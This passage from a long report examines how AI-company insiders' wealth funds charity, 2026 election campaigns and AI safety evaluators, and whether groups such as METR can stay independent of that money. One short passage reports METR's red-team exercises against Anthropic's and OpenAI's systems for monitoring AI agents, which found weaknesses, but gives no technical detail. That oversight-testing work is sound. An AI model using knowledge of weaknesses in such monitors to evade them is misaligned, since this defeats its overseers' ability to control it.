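He exceeded this with $51 million. Using the year's lowest price kept the promise affordable even after a crash, but it left recipients with much of the risk. If ether had fallen to $1,000 for a single day, the year's minimum would have dropped to $20 million. A donor who wanted to protect recipients could instead promise a fixed dollar amount and set aside enough cash to pay it.

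Coefficient Giving has tried to bring in more donors, and Tuna says it directed more than $200 million from people other than her and Moskovitz in 2025. But The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* reports that outside donors had mostly supported global health until then. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantees therefore still depended largely on the couple.

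Anthropic's employees could change this, because thousands of them can now give. The shares they donated in August 2026 were worth an estimated $670 million to $2 billion before the match, which is probably more than Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in total by late 2025. But these donations are for all causes, and much of the money may still be in donor-advised funds.

These new donors would make the field depend less on any one person's judgement and more on one company's share price. Anthropic's founders, its employees, Tallinn and the nonprofit that holds the Moskovitz stake all own Anthropic stock. If the share price fell by half, most of the largest prospective donors to AI safety would become poorer at the same time. The earlier Facebook and cryptocurrency fortunes came from different companies, though both fell in 2022.

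Their shared dependence on Anthropic also complicates advocacy, because a law that slowed the company down might reduce the value of the shares that pay for the campaign to pass it. Donors who are unsure about the law may prefer to fund research that doesn't threaten the company's profits.

### What employees risk and what they know

Apart from Musk, none of these donors had built a career at a frontier AI company. When Tallinn complained that Anthropic had not signed the pause letter, the company could not fire him or cancel shares he already owned. Hannah, the invented engineer, could lose her job and about $1.4 million of unvested options for saying the same thing. Tallinn could also invest elsewhere, while Hannah might need her manager's reference to find another job in a small industry.

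She is also much less famous. Newspapers will quote a billionaire's general warning about AI because he is a billionaire, but they are unlikely to print the same warning from an unknown engineer. To be worth quoting, she would need to know something specific, such as that her team skipped a safety test before a release.

The donors rarely had that kind of knowledge. Tallinn told Äripäev that he invested in AI companies to be present and talk to the people there, which gave him a better view than most outsiders had. His seat on DeepMind's board and Karnofsky's on OpenAI's gave them even more access. But directors owe duties to their organisation and usually have to keep its business confidential, and an investor who publishes what he hears in private may be told less afterwards.

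Tallinn can pay METR to test a model, and if he stopped speaking about AI, other well-known people would still repeat his general warnings. But if Hannah stays silent about the skipped test, the public may never learn of it, no matter how much she gives to METR.

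## Insiders' money in elections and lobbying

Charities and donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns, so insiders who want to influence congressional elections have to give the money themselves. They have given far less to politics than to charity, but their political giving is more visible because federal regulators publish the names and employers of many political donors.

### Limits and disclosure

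In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and a general election, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) also caps gifts to a traditional political action committee (PAC), which may pass money to candidates, at $5,000 a year. Gifts to super PACs have no cap, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *2025-2026 Federal Contribution Limits* (2025).

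| Recipient | Limit for an individual | Are the donor's name and employer public? |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate for Congress | $3,500 per election | Yes, above $200 |
| Traditional PAC | $5,000 a year | Yes, above $200 |
| Super PAC | None | Yes, above $200 |
| Advocacy group | None | Usually not |

Campaigns prize direct gifts because they decide how to spend them. A super PAC can't coordinate with the candidate it supports, and a clumsy advertisement can hurt him. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* argues that employees' direct gifts may therefore achieve more per dollar than super PAC spending. (The newsletter's main donor is Coefficient Giving.)

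Someone whose shares have risen a lot can fund an advocacy group more cheaply than a super PAC. According to Transformer, donors can give shares to such groups without paying capital gains tax, but campaign donations don't get this tax treatment. The Californian who would have $62,900 left for a super PAC after selling $100,000 of shares could give an advocacy group the full $100,000. The group can pass some of its money to a super PAC, whose filings will then usually name the group instead of her.

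A gift to a campaign or super PAC, by contrast, is partly a public statement. If Hannah, the invented Anthropic engineer, gives $3,500 to a candidate who wants to regulate AI, anyone, including her manager, can find her name by searching the FEC's records for Anthropic employees, though the records don't include her reasons.

Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at OpenAI, donated to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes the one OpenAI president Greg Brockman helps fund. He told WIRED he was worried that his four years of research on AI's harms to society would go to waste without rules that hold companies accountable.

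### What OpenAI and Anthropic workers gave

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) is the most detailed account of these donations. It analyzes federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and was published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Much of the money went to two Democrats running for Congress, Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in San Francisco, who had each written a state bill to regulate AI companies.

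| Recipient | From Anthropic | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, a super PAC for AI safeguards | $1 million from Dario Amodei, $2.2 million from five employees | No large gifts reported |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Bores | $790,000 from one employee | $200,000 from one employee |
| Guardrails Alliance | No large gifts reported | $205,000 from two employees |
| Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 employees | $86,000 from 16 employees |
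| Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 from 34 employees | $93,000 from 17 employees |
| Leading the Future, a super PAC against strict AI rules | No large gifts reported | $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna |

Anthropic's employees gave to the same side as their chief executive, while OpenAI's gave to the opposite side from their president and to some of the same recipients as people at Anthropic. Fearn (2026), citing an earlier WIRED report, counts seven current OpenAI employees who gave Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000 in total. Both counts can be right if five of the seven gave small sums.

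OpenAI's workers are more clearly split from Brockman than from the leadership as a whole. Sam Altman gave $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced a bill on AI security, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000.

A few people also gave most of the money. At most three OpenAI employees gave $405,000, or 69%, of the $584,000 in worker contributions shown in the table. At Anthropic, seven people, including Amodei, gave about 90% of the $4.4 million total. The 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores were roughly 1% of the staff. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors are a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and "presumably" job security.

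The filings therefore can't show what most employees think. An OpenAI engineer may agree with Brockman but see no point in adding $3,500 to his $25 million. Others may have stayed below the $200 threshold or given to advocacy groups, which don't have to name their donors. The employer field also contains mistakes. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from someone listed at OpenAI who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Filings also can't show whether a donor would have criticised her company publicly if she hadn't donated.

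Even the largest of these sums are small for Anthropic's insiders. Their $4.4 million is less than 1% of the lowest estimate of what employees gave to charity in August 2026 alone. This is unsurprising, since taxes and the company's match strongly favour charity.

### Leading the Future

Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. It wants one national AI framework instead of separate state laws, and generally opposes strict rules. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. An affiliated advocacy group, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

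The main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Four people had given $75 million of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each.

The network itself said its affiliated groups had together raised much more, over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, and some may have been promised but not yet paid, since NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes the $140 million as committed.

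The Brockmans had promised a further $25 million but dropped the gift after heavy pressure from OpenAI employees. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on internal Slack messages. On 1 June, the company's chief strategy officer previewed a statement on political advocacy to staff. In the published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs, that Brockman's support was personal and that no outside political group spoke for the company. The objections grew after Leading the Future helped defeat Bores later that month.

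If the complaints caused Brockman to withdraw, they kept more than 40 times as much money out of Leading the Future as OpenAI workers are known to have given to the other side. The employees would then have influenced a political fight without spending anything, which they could do only because they worked at OpenAI. They complained inside the company, so they were not speaking out in the sense used here.

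Transformer has questioned how separate OpenAI is from the network, in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. According to the report, OpenAI has acknowledged that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was starting. The company says he is not currently involved, and Leading the Future says it has never received money from OpenAI.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

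Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the main opposing network. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, lobbies and campaigns for safety standards, transparency and whistleblower protections. Of the three super PACs tied to it, Public First supports candidates of both parties, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans.

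Public First Action had raised $80 million before the November elections, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its donations were about nine times what Amodei and the employees gave personally in the Mission Local figures. Because the money came from the company, employees who disagree with the donations can't take back their share.

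Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate (quoted in PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, 2026). The money can pay for lobbying and [advertisements about AI policy]. But the gifts may have increased the network's election spending, because they free up other donors' money.

Suppose a group has $20 million that it may spend on anything, and plans to put half into public education and half into elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can pay for its education work with the company's gift and move the $10 million it had planned for education into elections, which doubles its election spending without breaking the gift's condition.

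No public evidence shows that Public First Action planned its budget this way, but it did pass nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, which is over $20 million more than Public First Action had reportedly raised from donors other than Anthropic. Later gifts, direct donations to the super PACs, or issue advertising (if the network counts it in its total) could explain the difference.

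The safety side had more money than its super PAC filings showed. On 30 June the three Public First super PACs together held about $2.1 million, while Leading the Future's main super PAC held $31.5 million. But much of the Public First network's money was in its advocacy group, which doesn't file the same reports.

### Alex Bores's campaign

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress that the party was almost certain to hold.

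In December 2025, six months before the vote, Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements in Bores's district. In one, it accused him of wanting to "crush innovation" and claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried supported him. Popular Information judged the claim about Bankman-Fried inaccurate. Bores had received money from people associated with effective altruism, which Bankman-Fried had once backed.

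By February 2026, three-quarters of Bores's campaign donations had come from outside New York, many of them from wealthy people concerned about AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, set up Dream NYC and was its only funder until the end of 2025.

By the primary on 23 June, groups favouring AI safeguards had spent $19 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bloomberg later put Public First's spending at $15 million, which leaves about $4 million for Dream NYC and other groups. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote.

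The money may have made a difference even though the side that spent more than twice as much lost. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million to support Lasher. If that counts as spending against Bores, the two sides were nearly equal, at $19 million and $18 million. Lasher was also the favourite before the vote, and nobody knows how Bores would have done without outside help.

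Transformer reports that the attacks on Bores prompted other wealthy donors to support him, and that Public First's help let his opponents portray him as beholden to billionaires. Some of the $19 million spent supporting him may therefore have gone to repairing damage done by the $8 million spent against him, or by the support itself. A single race isn't enough evidence to separate these effects.

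Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted lawmakers to expect an attack if they pushed for regulation without the industry's agreement, while Public First wanted them to expect help. On that view, Leading the Future's spending produced the example it wanted to set.

Leading the Future did not get a friendlier member of Congress, though. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. The group also lost supporters because of the victory. Brockman withdrew, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not give again.

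### The November 2026 elections

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped spending on close races. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
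|---|---|---|
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races undecided at the time of the count | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |

The win rates make Leading the Future look more successful than it was. It supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway, and some of them had hardly taken a position on AI. Public First spent more than three times as much per candidate and chose several people who had made AI regulation central to their careers. Wiener won, as did Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI legislation in Colorado. Anthropic employees had given Rutinel's campaign about $192,000, according to filings compiled by Transformer. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that several Republicans whom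 the network supported lost.

Leading the Future's most conspicuous loss was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million trying to keep Darline Graham, a Republican senator, in office. She lost in a state Donald Trump won by 18 points. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates, a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, and both lost.

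Carson called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats had a very good year and won in places where neither network had spent anything. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, but that doesn't show that they voted on the issue. In an earlier survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

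Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee their support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules its donors oppose. Public First had also run advertisements for him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation can't pass the Senate without 60 votes. Public First therefore needs 60 senators to pass a bill, while Leading the Future needs only 41 to block one. This means a few friendly lawmakers help Leading the Future more than Public First, unless Leading the Future wants to pass a national law that overrides the states, which would also take 60 votes.

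### Whether the spending serves the donors' employers

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to suit one's own company. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote in 2025 that it was pursuing such a strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Gold, 2026, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*). A law that requires safety tests and incident reports could hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic, which can easily afford them and already does much of this work.

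Anthropic replies that its concern about safety is genuine and that it wants flexible rules that keep the benefits of AI. The details of the laws it has backed partly support this claim. The RAISE Act's $100 million threshold spared small start-ups, though not mid-sized competitors. In June 2026 Amodei went further, proposing that governments be able to block the release of dangerous models, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. That power would apply to Anthropic's most profitable products. The company has also strained its relations with the White House by supporting regulation, which a firm interested only in profit might have avoided.

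None of this proves that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a rule can help Anthropic against its competitors and still make AI safer. Lawmakers can judge a testing requirement by whether the tests catch dangerous models and how much they cost, regardless of who paid for the campaign.

Leading the Future's donors face a similar charge, and their link to profit is more direct. Brockman holds a stake in OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it, and lighter rules would lower OpenAI's costs. The group answers that a single national framework would create jobs and protect users, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies.

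The best evidence of individual employees' motives comes from donations that go against their employer's apparent interest. An Anthropic researcher who funds Public First may act from conviction, but she is also supporting rules that her company wants. Company interest doesn't explain the donations from the OpenAI employees who funded Guardrails Alliance, or from the Google DeepMind engineer who gave Public First $250,000. Strict rules could reduce the value of their shares, and the OpenAI donors publicly opposed their company's president. An Anthropic employee could offer comparable evidence by funding a campaign for a rule that Anthropic opposes.

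## Who receives the money and whether they can still criticise the companies

Insiders have promised far more to charity than they have given to politics, but AI safety is only one of the causes that may receive that money. Observers also expect large gifts to global health and animal welfare, especially to groups connected with effective altruism, KSL reports. Local charities may benefit too, though the $50 million pledge to San Francisco nonprofits came from Anthropic itself and is weak evidence of what its staff will support. The founders haven't chosen recipients, so these expectations rest on donors' past giving and on what employees have told interviewers.

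### How the expected money compares with AI safety spending

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, made the most widely quoted forecast in May 2026. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy, according to The Next Web's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). If they gave away 10% of it each year, charities would receive $37 billion. She said this could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors gave the money away faster.

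Much of the $370 billion belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not an insider. At Anthropic's offer price, the founders' pledged shares were worth $112.2 billion, the employees' pledged shares $20.1 billion and the company's matching shares $45.7 billion, for a total of $178 billion. Paying out 10% a year, as Ransohoff assumes, would provide $17.8 billion annually, but nobody has promised that rate. A 5% rate, roughly the minimum for private foundations, would provide $8.9 billion. Little of the money can arrive before the lock-ups end in 2027.

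Current spending on AI safety is much smaller. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half also has to cover animal welfare and other causes, so AI safety gets at most about $1 billion and probably much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round totaled $63.6 million. Together, the two funders are spending at most about $1.1 billion on AI safety this year.

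If a tenth of the $17.8 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive almost $1.8 billion a year from Anthropic's insiders and the match alone. A twentieth would be $890 million, more than Coefficient Giving had reportedly spent on AI safety in total by late 2025.

### What limits growth

Some charities can absorb large sums fairly easily. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, so it can spend more by reaching more of them. But recipients need mobile phones, which cost about $15 each, and KSL reports that GiveDirectly has spent part of 2026 building a supply chain to provide more phones.

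AI safety groups need researchers, who are harder to supply than money. For example, Beth Barnes, chief executive of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has said that it lacks talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

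In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in total. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Even if all 35 employees earned the highest advertised salary, a total of $17.6 million a year, the new commitments could pay them for about four years. METR also has computing and other costs and plans new projects, but it would struggle to hire quickly enough to spend several times as much.

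The AI companies want to hire the same people that donors want to fund. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has said that the US and British governments' AI safety institutes also struggle to keep staff. When AI shares rise, donors have more to give, but the companies can also offer these researchers more. An engineer with a few million dollars of vested shares can afford to take a lower salary at a nonprofit, which partly offsets the problem.

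New researchers also need managers. If a group of 35 doubles in size and each manager can supervise six people, it needs about six more managers, who have to come from a field that was tiny ten years ago.

Grantmakers are also in short supply. Twelve evaluators recommended $34.3 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, or about $2.9 million each. At that rate, the field would need more than 300 evaluators to distribute $890 million. Fewer would be needed if grants were larger. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving made one grant of $22.7 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. But large grants tend to go to groups that funders already know, and they make those groups more dependent on one funder.

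### How grantmakers and advisers are preparing

Coefficient Giving has begun spending faster. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to fund the same work later. It described the increase as a one-off. Berger told an audience that month that his organisation "might grow a lot" but he did not expect it to dominate. He has also said it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

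Other groups are getting to know the advisers who help wealthy people plan their giving. Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare. He told the Associated Press that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees, but that his relationships with advisers may matter more. Anyone who can find a new billionaire's email address will ask for money, he said, so his group has tried to be "gentle and slow".

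Longview Philanthropy is one such adviser. It also runs pooled funds, which combine several donors' money and let its staff choose the grants. METR is among the recipients. A pooled fund suits an engineer who has $2 million to donate and no time to read applications. But if hundreds of engineers make the same choice, a few advisers will decide which critics of the AI industry have the money to hire staff.

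### How a gift can discourage criticism

Suppose a group that tests AI models has a budget of $6 million a year, and half of it comes from Hannah, the invented engineer, and some of her colleagues at Anthropic. The group finds a serious fault in a new Claude model a month before these donors decide whether to renew their gifts. None of them has asked the group to favour Anthropic. But the director knows that losing them would mean laying off half the staff, so she might soften the report or delay it until they have renewed.

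A grant can also give a group an interest in a company's share price. If a foundation holds Anthropic shares and funds the group, a fall in the price leaves the foundation with less to give. For most reports this incentive is weak. Take a foundation with $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares that pays out 10% of its assets each year and gives the group 0.3% of the payout, or about $2.3 million. A critical report that cut the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $77 million, and the group would lose:

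$77 million × 0.10 × 0.003 = $23,100 a year

A finding that wiped out 90% of Anthropic's value would cost the group about $2.1 million a year, more than a third of its $6 million budget. The incentive to stay quiet is therefore strongest for the most serious findings. A fall in share prices would also affect groups that have found nothing. The Next Web points out that a sharp fall in AI shares would shrink the money for checking AI companies just when the checking might matter more.

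Friendships and careers can have a similar effect. Many people who test AI models once worked at the companies that make them. They may not want to accuse former colleagues of carelessness, and some may hope to go back. Hashim compares this to the movement of staff between government agencies and the industries they regulate. But working at the companies also makes people better testers, because they know how the companies operate and which questions to ask.

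These ties haven't stopped people in the field from criticising Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that several prominent safety figures openly broke with the company before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets standards for AI companies, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

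Donors can also change the debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one group wants better safety tests and another wants to halt the development of stronger models. Anthropic employees, who mostly believe their company should exist, give to the first group every year. After five years, it has 50 researchers and the second has three. Both groups still say what they believe, but lawmakers hear from the first far more often.

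AI wealth also funds harsher critics. Tallinn and Moskovitz both supported PauseAI Global in 2026, although the $1.5 million they recommended was equal to only about 2% of that funding round.

### What companies' grants did to nonprofits' comments

The closest statistical evidence comes from corporate philanthropy. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may send it comments, and the agency discusses them when it publishes the final version. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2018), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments that companies and nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016 with grants from the companies' charitable foundations. They then measured how closely the nonprofits' comments resembled the companies'.

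Bertrand and colleagues found that shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, and the researchers checked that the similar wording did not conceal opposite opinions. When a company's recent grantees commented alongside it, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written. The researchers concluded that companies use grants to obtain favourable comments.

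An agency that hears the same argument from a soft-drink maker and a health charity may think two independent parties agree. In the 2010s, nonprofits that had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo spoke out against new rules on sugary drinks, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Chicago Booth reports that researchers call such grants "virtually undetectable" for citizens and officials who lack detailed data.

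The timing of the comments makes coincidence unlikely. But a company might give money to a nonprofit that already agrees with it and is about to say so, in which case the grant would amplify an existing opinion rather than change it. The results don't show how many nonprofits changed their position, although officials would get a distorted picture either way.

These findings apply most directly to money from AI companies themselves, such as Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action or future grants from its Public Benefit Fund. They apply less directly to gifts from employees like Hannah, who has no lobbying department and may want stricter rules than Anthropic does. If she gives anonymously through a donor-advised fund, the recipient doesn't know whom to please, but officials and journalists can't see the connection either.

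When Anthropic matches an employee's gift on its old terms, the company supplies three-quarters of the shares and the employee chooses the cause. A charity that depends on matched gifts has reason to worry about the company's opinion as well as the donor's, because Anthropic could make the match less generous for future staff, as it has done once before.

A testing group also has less freedom than a commenter on a draft rule, because other researchers may be able to repeat its tests. The group can still choose which tests to run and how prominently to report a bad result.

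### METR's rule against insiders' money

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Some of its staff previously worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its first large grant came in 2024 from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), published by METR, puts METR's share at about $17 million.

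METR was once open to donations from individual employees of the companies it tests, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes described this policy on the Effective Altruism Forum and named it as one of several conflicting incentives.

The present rule is much stricter. METR's *Why donate?* says the group can't accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Hannah therefore can't give METR her shares or recommend a grant to it from her donor-advised fund. If METR had accepted employees' gifts and Anthropic had matched hers, a gift of 1,000 shares would have brought METR 4,000 shares, worth $332,000 at the offer price. METR can afford to refuse that money because it has plenty from other donors. A new group with a staff of two might have to close if it adopted the same rule.

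As worded, the rule covers employees but not former employees or outside investors, who may own just as many shares. It also may not cover pooled funds. If an Anthropic employee gives to a fund whose managers independently choose METR, the grant isn't clearly "at the direction of" the employee.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although they give it significant free use of their models. Its named supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's AI Security Institute and donors from the trading firm Jane Street. It also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations. A small part of its income comes from advising the European Union's AI Office.

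### The September 2026 allegation

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and suggested METR as one. Two days later the writer Kevin Bass accused METR of depending on Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion into his foundation, Good Ventures, which supported METR's funders, and that many of those funders would fail if Anthropic did. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote, and he called for Congress to investigate. Protos, which had not checked Bass's claims, reported that the post drew nearly five million views.

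Moskovitz replied that his foundation held the shares and that he gained nothing personally. Berger replied that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving. According to METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes, the group has never taken payment for assessments that identify a company and tries to find "broad and independent funders".

Moskovitz replied to a charge of personal enrichment, which was not Bass's main point. A foundation with more valuable shares has more to give away, even if its founder gains nothing. Berger's answer is more relevant, but it doesn't name the nonprofit that does hold the shares.

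Bass's $7.7 billion appears to come from applying Forbes' upper estimate of the stake, 0.8% of Anthropic, to the company's valuation in May:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

The stake was worth at most $7.7 billion at that valuation, but Bass presented that figure as a minimum. He also claimed that the shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing listed $10.1 billion of assets. If that total leaves out the Anthropic shares, adding $7.7 billion gives $17.8 billion, and the shares would be about 43% of it. At the listing price, a 0.8% stake would be worth $12 billion, or 54% of the portfolio. His claim could therefore have become true by November, but only if Good Ventures owns the shares, the stake is as large as it could be and the other assets have kept their value.

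The connection to METR is weaker still. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though its list is incomplete and it doesn't say who pays into the pooled funds. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, while METR was still part of it. That grant is small next to the $71 million METR raised in 2026, and it is a much weaker tie than being paid by Anthropic.

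Bass could have made a better case with Tallinn. Tallinn was the only funder listed for METR in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and his Anthropic stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price, about twice the figure Bass gave for Moskovitz's. METR's rule doesn't exclude him, because he is an investor and not an employee. Another funder, Schmidt Sciences, gets its money from Eric Schmidt's Google fortune. METR therefore has funders who gain when AI shares rise, but they don't all depend on the same company, and several of its other supporters have no known stake in any AI company.

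### How METR has treated Anthropic

METR's published work offers some evidence of its independence. In May 2026 it reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of its own models. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also said that the survey gave little information about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

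METR has also tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. In October it reported similar results at OpenAI after a three-week exercise with Redwood Research. These unwelcome findings about both companies count against the idea that METR protects Anthropic.

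A sceptic could reply that METR tends to correct Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in an October 2026 review, METR questioned the company's method but agreed that the risk was low. A friendly evaluator might write such a review, but so might a strict one if the risk really was low. A finding that gave Anthropic reason to cancel a major release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

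METR also depends on the companies for access, which no donation policy can change. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block their publications. It may ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

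METR's terms are good compared with those of SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that has less access and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. But Protos reports that METR's agreement was for eight weeks, and an evaluator that wants an extension has a reason to keep a good relationship with the company, much as a charity does before a grant renewal. METR could also lose its access even if its funding stayed the same.

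Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and pays for the work itself. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture therefore has the direct financial tie that METR has avoided.

### What other groups promise

METR bans employees' gifts, Epoch AI relies on disclosure, and two journalism organisations have rules about how money may affect their work.

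| Group | Published policy | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees | Some funders own AI shares, and companies control access |
| Epoch AI | Lists donations of $70,000 or more, with amounts and dates | About $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Gives donors no control over its reporting | Coefficient Giving had supplied most of its funding as of 2025 |
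| Transformer | Takes no advertising and no payment from companies for coverage | Coefficient Giving is its main donor |

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* also bars reporters from accepting gifts worth more than about $50 and from directly covering a company if they have a serious conflict of interest, such as a spouse who works there.

Readers can use Epoch AI's list to judge how much the organisation depends on its funders, but disclosing a $22.7 million grant doesn't make losing it any easier. Tarbell's rule keeps donors from rewriting articles, though an editor may still wonder, unprompted, how a donor will react.

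Bass's argument about Moskovitz's money fits the other three groups in the table better than it fits METR, because all three rely heavily on Coefficient Giving. But most of that money came from Facebook shares, and Berger says the couple's Anthropic shares went elsewhere.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The $6 million testing group could look for more donors. If 20 people gave $300,000 each, it could lose any one of them and keep 95% of its budget. But the director would have to spend much more of her time raising money, and each donor might want a different report. More donors would also help little if all 20 worked at Anthropic. A crash in the company's shares would hurt them all at once, and a report that angered one might anger the rest. The group would be safer with six donors whose money came from different industries.

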